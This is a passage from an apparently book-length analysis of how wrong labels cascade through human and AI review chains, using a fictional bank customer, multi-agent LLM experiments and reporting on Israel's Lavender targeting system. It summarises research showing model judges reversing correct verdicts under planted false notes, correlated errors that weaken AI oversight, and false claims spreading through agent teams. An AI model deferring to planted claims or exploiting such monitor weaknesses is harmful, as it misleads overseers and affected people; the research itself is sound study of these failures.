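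The tendency to follow an earlier answer from a machine is called *automation bias*. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right 82% of the time with a correct suggestion but only 46% with a wrong one.

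#### Language models as reviewers

Language models behave similarly, even when they can check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether another agent has completed its task and can run code or query a database to find out. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly and passed the work. The researchers then added a note stating that a domain expert had already found some requirements unmet. The judge confirmed the 200 rows again but failed the work. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, false notes like this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had got right without them.

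Brown and colleagues had a panel of other models compare each reversal with the judge's original run. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two smaller judges also deferred, but more of their errors came from stopping at the first sign that supported the note or from inventing evidence for it. Telling a judge to investigate more might not help, since the Claude judges deferred slightly more often in runs where they took more steps.

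Notes had the strongest effect when they confidently stated something as fact, especially when they attributed it to an expert. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. The agent's phrase "a known mule" in Ana's case is therefore close to the worst way to pass on a score of 0.71. Hedging reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A note along the lines of "I only skimmed this, but I think the agent might have failed" still reversed roughly one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes alleging failure did more damage than notes alleging success. These were software and research tasks, so it is only a guess that accusations against people influence later judgments more than clearances do.

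*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests a case closer to status inference. The researchers used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had decided the correct category for each message, and an older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without the old label, and 11.3% when the prompt included it. The researchers also attached false labels to messages that the older model had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these right without a label, but switched to the false label on 17 of them. The prompt with the label also described the item as a revision and gave an attempt number, so the label may not account for the whole effect.

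### The look-alike in the line-up

Face recognition shows how a second check can reuse the evidence behind the first. Police search a large database for the faces most similar to one in a camera image. If the real offender isn't in the database, the search still returns someone who looks like them. Officers may then show that person's photo to a witness, who picks it out because of the same resemblance. The case file now contains a match and an eyewitness identification, but the identification adds little independent evidence.

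In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after a face recognition search returned his photo and a security contractor picked it out. The contractor had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the surveillance video that also supplied the search image. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a search returned his photo and the victim of an indecent exposure identified him. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and phone data placed him miles away. Both facts were available to the police, but looking only for evidence that confirmed the match would not have uncovered them.

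It is unclear how common this is, because police often don't disclose that they used face recognition. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after a match. It found that 15 of 23 police departments with detailed records had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

People disagree about whether the facial recognition software is to blame. Police forces generally instruct officers to treat a match as a lead, not an identification. After Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in 2023, the city's police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the technology. Critics reply that a machine's match predictably changes how officers and witnesses judge later evidence. Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, the city's officers may no longer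 arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A second judge can repeat the first judge's error even without seeing its label. In the marketing data of Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the older model in 66% of the 222 cases when that label was hidden, and in 82% when it was shown. Most of the repeated errors would therefore have occurred without anchoring, perhaps because the messages were hard or the two models had learned similar things.

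Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A vote among the 15 models in that test was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

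Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. By the formula for correlated sources given earlier, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People often disagreed about these questions too, but the questions' difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

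Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities grew, and that models give higher marks to models that resemble them. Acting as a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

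Newer models share the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much here, because frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as three from Google. The comparison of 71 models, however, found more overlap within a company.

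When models share errors, an applicant can be rejected by every employer that uses them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also simulated up to 20 employers filling identical jobs, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its own randomly chosen model ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of that difference is justified, since a poor candidate for one of these jobs is a poor candidate for all of them, but applicants whom the models misjudge also have few other employers to turn to.

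### When a reviewer does overturn a label

Cascades that rest on information alone break easily because they contain only the first few people's clues, however many people have joined. One new piece of public evidence can be enough to make the next person consult her own clue again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for 1,000 people whose own clues are right 75% of the time. Without outside evidence, they end in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public clue per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

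Conformity is much harder to break when people fear being penalized for disagreeing. Neill distinguishes informational cascades from *reputational* ones, in which people follow others to protect their standing. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when dissenters face penalties, agreement grows stronger as more people join, and small shocks no longer break it. An analyst who fears blame for clearing a mule may keep the label on Ana's account even after reading her tenancy agreement.

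Evidence that settles the question helps reviewers resist a false label. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, judges gave in less often on programming tasks that came with tests than on tasks involving files, which are harder to verify. The researchers suspect that this difference in verifiability is the reason, though they did not measure it. There is no such test for whether Ana knew she was handling criminal money.

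Instructions to ignore earlier verdicts have had mixed results. Brown and colleagues added one line warning the judge that any prior review might be unreliable. False notes then overturned 5% of the judge's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But correct notes also fixed fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. At these rates, the warning improves accuracy only if the judge is right in more than about 58% of its disagreements with the note. About a third of the corrections came from better checking, and the rest came from the same deference that led the judge to accept false notes.

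In the marketing test, a warning eliminated the measured loss of accuracy from false labels, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments switched to the false label. On a separate task where GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the same kind of warning did not reduce the influence of an earlier low score, and asking the model to reason step by step increased it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that misleading labels had little effect on its model judges under the simplest procedure, but that one small model followed them almost completely under another. These results differ enough that a bank would have to test its own reviewer on its own cases.

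Choosing reviewers that differ from one another also helps, to a degree. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the vote from 90% to 91.5%. However, a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though often by less than one or two per 100 questions. The largest drop, 4.3 per 100, was on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.

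## Error cascades in pipelines of language-model agents

Agents in a pipeline usually have different jobs, so each one builds on the previous agent's output and has little reason to question it, whereas reviewers who look at the same case can disagree.

Suppose Ana's bank divides an investigation among three agents. The first reads her transfers, misses the tenancy agreement, and writes "the customer forwards money for a third party". A program copies this sentence into the second agent's *context*, the text a language model receives as input. The second agent, whose job is to find associates, looks for the third party and reports that a flatmate "supplies funds to the mule". The third agent drafts a summary about two members of a network. When the first agent reads that summary before updating the file, it looks like a second opinion, but it is based on the first agent's own sentence, and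 no agent has examined any new evidence about Ana.

### One false statement in six frameworks

In 2026, researchers measured this kind of spread in six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then tracked the notice through the team's messages. They counted an agent as having *adopted* the falsehood if it used the notice or relied on it in its own output, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it.

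The frameworks connect agents in three ways. In a *chain*, each agent passes its work to the next. In a *star*, a coordinator exchanges messages with workers who don't talk to each other directly. In a *mesh*, every agent reads every message. The notice moved down the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread quickly to the workers once the coordinator had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached everyone within about three messages. By the end, all agents in five of the six frameworks had adopted it, as had 89% in the sixth. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the spread.

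These figures probably overstate how easily an ordinary error spreads, because the researchers put the notice in the agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. When they inserted a bare false claim as a normal message, it rarely reached the finished product, although it did in 47% of runs with one combination of framework and task. More persuasive versions reached it in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that confident notes sway a model judge more than hedged ones.

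### When a false claim takes hold

The researchers described the spread with a model of the kind used for epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false claim at step t. The *adoption rate*, β, is the chance that an agent takes the claim from one colleague who holds it. The *recovery rate*, δ, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it during a step. Finally, aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if it doesn't. The update rule is then

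sᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ(t) − δsᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

The second term removes agents that recover, and the last adds new adopters. The product, written ∏, is the chance that an agent does not adopt the claim from any colleague it reads. If β is 0.27, an agent has a 27% chance of adopting the claim after reading one colleague that holds it, 47% after reading two, and 61% after reading three. Repetition therefore makes adoption more likely even if all three colleagues got the claim from the same source.

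While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is the table of which agents read which, and its *spectral radius*, ρ(A), measures how fast exposure multiplies as messages circulate. If each agent starts with the number 1, and every round its number is replaced by the sum of the previous round's numbers for the agents it reads, then ρ(A) is the long-run growth factor per round.

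| Layout of three agents | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | ρ(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 2 |
| Star (coordinator first) | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 2 | 1.41 |
| One-way chain | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the star double every two rounds, so they grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, per round. If agents drop a false claim 10% of the time, the claim spreads in the mesh when β is above 5% and in the star when β is above about 7%.

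A one-way chain never meets the condition, yet the chains in the experiment ended up full of the false claim. This is because ρ(A) measures growth through loops, in which a claim can return to agents that have already seen it. A chain has no loops, but a claim will still reach the end if it survives each handoff. The researchers call their condition a heuristic, and a bank whose programs pass a label in one direction can take no reassurance from it.

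They also estimated β and δ from the runs with the more persuasive claims:

| Framework | Layout | Adoption rate β | Recovery rate δ | Runs in which the claim reached the finished product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 0.985 | 0.002 | 96.1% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 0.593 | 0.000 | 94.4% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 0.363 | 0.002 | 98.6% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 0.270 | 0.010 | 99.7% |
| LangGraph | Star | 0.470 | 0.000 | 99.7% |
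| CrewAI | Star | 0.220 | 0.020 | 42.2% |

Agents in the meshes were less likely than agents in the chains to adopt the claim from any one colleague, but they heard it from more colleagues, so the result was similar. The two stars differed greatly, so the layout alone does not determine the outcome. The fitted curves are rough, typically missing the observed share of adopters by about 17 percentage points. Even so, the estimated recovery rate did not exceed 2% per step in any framework, so agents nearly always kept a claim once they had adopted it.

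The researchers also tested late corrections. When they intervened at step 2, the agents had produced an average of one round of work containing the falsehood. By step 6, the average was 3.9 rounds. These figures measure how much work someone would need to redo, but not whether agents resist a late correction more strongly than an early one.

### Coordinators that catch errors and coordinators that spread them

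In the two star frameworks, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent. When it started with a worker, it reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it had to pass through the coordinator first.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, team type and set of tasks, up from 180 in an earlier version. It reports the much-quoted result that teams of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a coordinator amplify them by a factor of 4.4. On these figures, a coordinator seems to limit how much errors compound.

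The two figures are estimates, which Kim and colleagues made from the logs of each run, of how much extra computing work arises from coordination failures. They are not failure rates, which differ far less. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so no team could have failed even twice as often. Independent teams failed 63%, or 1.18 times as often as single agents, and teams with a coordinator failed 53.7%. Kim and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3 when they count failed tasks.

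The 17.2 figure also doesn't measure what happens when a claim passes from one agent to another, because the independent agents never saw each other's work. A program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so errors reached the final answer unchecked.

Coordinators caught some kinds of error. Single agents contradicted themselves in 12.3% to 18.7% of cases, compared with 9.1% for teams with a coordinator. Omissions of information that agents had already established fell from 15.8–25.2% of cases to 8.3%. But these teams needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for such overhead, the amplification figure no longer helped predict which teams would succeed.

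The benefit also depended on the task. On financial analysis, which agents could split into separate parts, coordinated teams scored 81% higher than single agents. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents. A fraud investigation can include both kinds of work. Agents can collect bank, phone and address records separately, but they have to infer a recruiter from a mule before they can infer an address from the recruiter.

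Both results about coordinators make sense once the coordinator's own errors are counted separately from the workers' errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses a team in which each of n workers handles a separate part, errs independently with probability p, and spoils the whole result if nobody catches the error. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the chance of a spoiled result is

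1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If four workers each err 10% of the time and nothing checks their work, 34% of results are spoiled. A coordinator that catches three-quarters of the errors reduces this to 9.6%. If the coordinator also errs 10% of the time and every worker accepts its errors, the share rises to 18.7%, and the coordinator's mistakes account for more than half of it. Kim and colleagues mainly measured how a coordinator reduces workers' errors, while the experiment that planted a claim with the coordinator measured how the coordinator's own errors spread to workers.

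In a bank, the agent that opens a case and tells the others whom to investigate acts as the coordinator. If it starts by labeling Ana a money mule, the worker agents that collect her records will all assume she is one. If it then compares their reports, it will find them consistent.

### When later agents reduce errors

Passing text along a chain can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared these with reference facts, and had a language model judge each claim. These checks produced a score from 0, for fully supported text, to 1, for unsupported text.

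In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The receiving agent corrected 35% of the claims, reduced the error in another 19%, left 21% as unsupported as before, and increased the error in 7%. Agents corrected a larger share of claims at the second handoff (39%) than at the first (32%).

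However, the answers became slightly less accurate as they became better supported. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769, lower than the 0.792 of a single agent working alone. The support score rose partly because later agents cut text. They deleted 11% of the claims, and in another 4% of cases they distorted or needlessly removed a correct claim. Unusual but true details are easily lost this way. If the first agent notes that Ana's outgoing payment matches the rent on her tenancy agreement, a later agent tidying the file may drop that note, even though it is the only sentence that explains her transfers.

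The order of the models makes the main result hard to interpret. Jamshidi and colleagues used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, and their averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went third in the main experiment. LLaMA may simply produce text that scores lower, which is better on this measure. When they separately compared different orders, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 still did better in last place than in first, where it averaged 0.418, so reading earlier answers seems to help, but by roughly 0.09 rather than the 0.15 in the main result.

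Unlike in the six frameworks, nobody planted a falsehood in these chains. The agents were also writing about subjects that all three models had been trained on, so a later agent had some evidence of its own. It could compare an earlier answer about photosynthesis, for example, with what it had learned in training. An agent inferring whether Ana collects rent has no such knowledge from training. The scores were best on photosynthesis and DNA and worst on black holes and the Roman Empire.

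### An agent that reads its own mistakes

A single agent's errors can also lead it to make more, because its earlier outputs stay in its context. Sinha and colleagues found this effect in their running-sum test and call it *self-conditioning*. When they filled the record of earlier turns with correct answers instead of planted errors, the largest models were almost perfect even at turn 100, so the length of the record was not the main problem for those models. The proposed explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

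"Thinking" models were immune to this effect, but the test did not measure whether they corrected earlier mistakes. It counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model can therefore score well by making no new mistakes while leaving an old one in place. Similarly, an agent that starts from the mistaken inference "Ana is a mule" can reason flawlessly and still carry the mistake forward.

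Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their earlier work had mixed results. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checking filled up their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting older turns worked better. That is easy with a running sum, because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, but an investigator who deletes the older part of a file may delete the evidence for a conclusion that remains in it.

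These tests used 2025 models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) studies models from the same Qwen3 family. It cites the result about thinking models alongside a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover once they take a wrong turn in a conversation. The closest evidence on newer models is about a related question, whether an agent can repair a task it has already got wrong.

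*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had models resume their own failed runs, without any hint that something was wrong, on office tasks that took 60 or more steps across several programs. The leading models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rescued only 22% to 24% of these runs. Models noticed the error at most 38% of the time, and they rescued none of the runs that had failed because of a planning error. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of tasks when it started afresh, so it was much better at doing the tasks than at repairing failed runs. Duan and colleagues found that agents recovered from about half of their errors, but they also counted errors in successful runs.

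Outside feedback seems to help agents recover from mistakes. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents that write software often fail to notice their mistakes but recover anyway, because failed tests and error messages reveal them. Agents that operate ordinary computer programs notice their mistakes but, without such feedback, stay stuck. Both papers report that computer-using agents seldom fix their errors, but they differ on how often the agents notice them, perhaps because the first paper concentrates on mistakes that leave nothing visible on the screen.

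*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning. Models that correct themselves without an outside check do not reliably become more accurate, and can become less so. The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones lie deeper in the reasoning and are harder for the model to find. If that is right, better models alone will not solve the problem.

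#### Notes that outlast the task

An agent with a memory can carry a mistake beyond the conversation in which it arose, though direct evidence of this is limited. Sinha and colleagues searched failed runs that another team had annotated for agents that kept repeating or building on their own earlier mistakes. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site, and 48% in a simulated household. In one household run, an early note left out which objects the agent had visited and what it had found there, and later notes followed the same pattern. The researchers warn that judging which steps were wrong in such runs is subjective.

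Memory can also prevent errors. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested agents on 185 tasks they had previously got wrong. Agents that simply tried again solved 9.7% of these tasks in all three later encounters. Agents that first repaired the mistake and stored a lesson from it solved 18.9%, nearly twice as many, but still failed at least once on about four tasks in five.

A stored lesson helps only if it is correct, and these tasks had answers that could show whether a repair had worked. A fraud agent might store the lesson that accounts that forward several small deposits belong to money mules. If the bank never learns that Ana was innocent, nothing marks the lesson as wrong, and the agent will apply it to the next person who collects rent.

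### Tracing each claim to its source

The team that tested the six frameworks also built a defence that leaves the agents and their connections unchanged. A program splits each message into individual claims before delivering it. The program also keeps a *lineage graph*, which records the source of each claim and the claims that support or contradict it.

The program compares each new claim with those it has already confirmed. If the new claim follows from them, the program passes it on. If it contradicts them, the program returns the message for rewriting, along with the conflicting evidence. If it does neither, the next step depends on the setting. In the fast setting, the program delivers the claim marked as uncertain and does not add it to the confirmed claims. The strict setting checks every such claim against outside evidence, and the balanced setting checks only those from influential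 agents, such as coordinators.

The researchers tested this on three of the frameworks and compared it with asking each agent to check its own messages:

| Method | Runs ending without the false claim | Runs ending with a usable result and without the false claim | Tokens per such result | Time per such result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
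| Lineage graph, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Lineage graph, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Lineage graph, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The strict setting uses almost three times as many tokens as the fast one and gives five percentage points more protection. Some individual results are weaker than the averages. On LangGraph, the fast setting kept out one kind of persuasive claim in only 58% of runs. Two rival methods kept the false claim out of 79% and 76% of runs, but mostly by disrupting the work, and only 11% and 16% of their runs ended with a usable result.

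The power to block messages was essential. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2% when there was no defence. This version still used about 35,000 tokens. A bank that marks a label "disputed" but lets every downstream program keep using it might likewise pay for the check and gain very little.

The defence worked by making agents adopt the claim less often. On LangGraph, the fast setting reduced the estimated adoption rate from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the estimated recovery rate did not rise, and was zero with the defence running. Under the researchers' condition for spread, the claim could therefore still spread, though more slowly, and a longer run might have ended with more agents holding it.

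The rule about contradictions can also protect false status inferences, because the program treats confirmed claims as trustworthy and sends back whatever conflicts with them. If "Ana is a mule" has been wrongly confirmed, and another agent then finds the tenancy agreement and writes that she isn't one, the program will return the correction as an error.

### What changes when the claim is about a person

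These experiments tested agents on sums, encyclopedic facts, software and office work. None asked agents to decide whether a person belonged to a category such as "fraudster". An error in a label should spread the same way, since a program copies "the customer is a money mule" into the next context just as it copies a wrong total. But the measured rates, such as a β of 0.47 or a 94% success rate, are not a sound basis for predicting what will happen in a fraud department.

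Recovery is probably harder when the error is a label on a person. The agents that recovered had usually encountered evidence outside their own text, such as a failed software test, or knew the subject from training. An agent has no tool for checking what Ana knew about the money. The bank could ask her, but an agent that already treats the label as settled has no reason to suggest asking.

It is harder to guess how readily agents would adopt such a label. A model might treat an accusation more cautiously than a notice about a data source. But a label from a bank's own fraud system looks official, and persuasive claims spread furthest in the experiments.

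The planted-claim tests also start with a falsehood every time, so they measure how often a false claim survives, not how often one arises. A bank would need both numbers. If one label in six is wrong, as in the Indian bank data, and the pipeline removes half of the wrong labels and none of the right ones, about one in eleven of the remaining labels is still wrong. If it removes only 2% of the wrong labels, the share stays at about one in six.

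Finally, a wrong label can change the evidence that comes next, whereas a wrong total doesn't change later numbers. For example, the freeze on Ana's account led to missed bills, which then became part of the evidence about her.

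## Targeting people: from a score to a strike in Gaza

An air strike cannot be undone the way Ana's bank can lift its freeze once it learns about the rent. The most detailed public account of a military chain of status inferences is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. It covers the first weeks of the war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. The main sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the systems. The army denies much of what they said.

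According to these officers, a program called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how closely they resembled known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People above a cut-off went on a list. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" reported when a listed person came home, and the air force then bombed the house.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the step takes on trust |
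|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, plus examples of known militants | A score from 1 to 100 | The examples really are militants, and the data belong to the right person |
| Cut-off | Scores | A list of up to 37,000 people | The error rate from an earlier sample still holds |
| Human check | A listed person | Permission to strike, subject to a limit on civilian deaths | The label |
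| Tracking | Names copied from the list | An alert that the person is home | The label, and the links between person, phone and house |
| Limit on civilian deaths | The target's rank and an estimate of how many people are in the house | Approval or refusal | The label, the rank and pre-war records of residents |
| Strike | The alert and the approval | A destroyed house | The target is still inside |

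### How scores became a list

A 2021 book describes a similar program, and +972 identified its author as the commander of the army's signals intelligence unit. The book suggests raising a person's score if they share a WhatsApp group with a known militant, change phones every few months or often move house. If Lavender used such criteria, the war would have raised civilians' scores, since people who flee their homes change address and lose or swap phones.

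At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and judged 90% of the selections correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the raw intelligence or why the program had selected someone, as +972 Magazine reported. If the 90% held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were on the list by mistake. Being on the list did not always lead to a strike, so this figure is not an estimate of deaths.

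The 90% also applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The invented figures below show how lowering the threshold can make a sample out of date. They assume a population of one million, including 30,000 militants.

| Cut-off | People listed | Militants among them | Wrongly listed | Precision |
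|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 13,500 | 1,500 | 90% |
| 80 | 25,000 | 19,500 | 5,500 | 78% |
| 70 | 45,000 | 24,500 | 20,500 | 54% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 triples the list but multiplies the number of wrongly listed people by almost 14. Only 5,000 of the last 20,000 people added are militants, so each has a 25% chance of being one. An officer who still relied on the first sample would put that chance at 90%.

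The army could also lengthen the list by changing its definition of a Hamas operative. B. said that under broader definitions the program returned police officers and civil defence workers, who do rescue work. The measured accuracy might not fall, because a reviewer using the same broad definition would mark a police officer as correct. The article describes the sample both as a test of "affiliation with Hamas" and as evidence that 10% of the targets were not in its military wing. These are not equivalent, since a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to the military wing.

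### Two errors and a 20-second check

The officers said that before the army bombed the home of a suspected junior militant, the only required check on the label was whether the target was a man. The armed wings had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. At that pace, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

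This check can remove women from the list, but it leaves every wrongly listed man on it.

A militant might give his phone to his brother. Lavender may then attribute the phone's history to the brother and put him on the list. Or Lavender may list the militant correctly, but the tracking program may follow his old phone and report that he is home when his brother is. Either way, the officer hears a man's voice and approves the strike. If the militant had given the phone to his wife, the same check would probably have caught the error. B. said that phones handed to a son, a brother or "just a random man" accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

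The second error starts before Lavender scores anyone. A source who worked with the team that trained it said the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. The training data also covered employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom this source did not consider militants. Lavender would then have learned to treat a civil servant's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy. A ministry employee who phones the same colleagues every day gets a higher score, a lower cut-off puts him on the list, and he passes the check because he is a man. If he had been in the accuracy sample, the reviewer might have counted him as correctly identified.

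Better phone records could fix the first error but would not help with the second, which affects everyone whose work produces similar calls. More training data of the same kind would reinforce the second error.

### From the person to the house

Where's Daddy? used names that officers copied from Lavender's list. One officer said he once added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The program did not recheck whether these people were militants. It inferred only that they were at home, and that inference could also be wrong.

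Hours sometimes passed between the alert and the strike. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he and his family had moved to another house. Two other families with children were in the bombed building.

The chance that all the inferences are right is again a product. Take the reported 90% for the label, and invent a 95% chance that the phone is with the right person and an 80% chance that he is still at home:

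0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.68

On these figures, about a third of strikes would rest on at least one wrong inference. Whether the inferences are right or wrong, the strikes harm the target's relatives and neighbours, because they are timed for his return home. According to UN figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families. This is consistent with frequent strikes on homes, but it does not show which strikes began with Lavender.

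Another program estimated how many civilians were in the house. According to the officers, it took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived counted as holding five. But families often flee together. If half the families leave, such a house holds either ten people or none, and an alert that one resident has just come home suggests ten. Displaced relatives may also have moved in. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

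The army then compared the estimate with a limit that depended on the target's rank. Two sources said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks, and B. said it fell to five at one point and then rose again. The sources said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. A wrong label therefore exposed a man to attack and also made the expected deaths of his family acceptable under these rules.

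The officers said the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets. It therefore had no routine way to find out whether a label had been wrong or whether the 90% figure from the sample still held.

### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives the army may attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that the army weighs the military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each target individually.

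These descriptions are partly compatible, because a database that holds a score for each person becomes a target list when an officer selects everyone above a certain number. They conflict on whether an analyst then examined each person again from scratch.

Besides accounts from anonymous sources, +972 obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the signals intelligence unit's data science and AI centre. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. His account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement about prediction. But he also stressed that people made the final decisions, and a lecture given before the war cannot show how officers used the results during it.

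The important numbers have weaker support. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, while the article attributes the 20 seconds and the lowered cut-off to B. The officers' accounts of the timing also differ. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, yet the army reportedly approved automatic use of the list about two weeks into the war. If both are right, fewer strikes relied on unchecked labels than the size of the list suggests. But another officer said everyone on Lavender's list went into the tracking systems a few weeks later.

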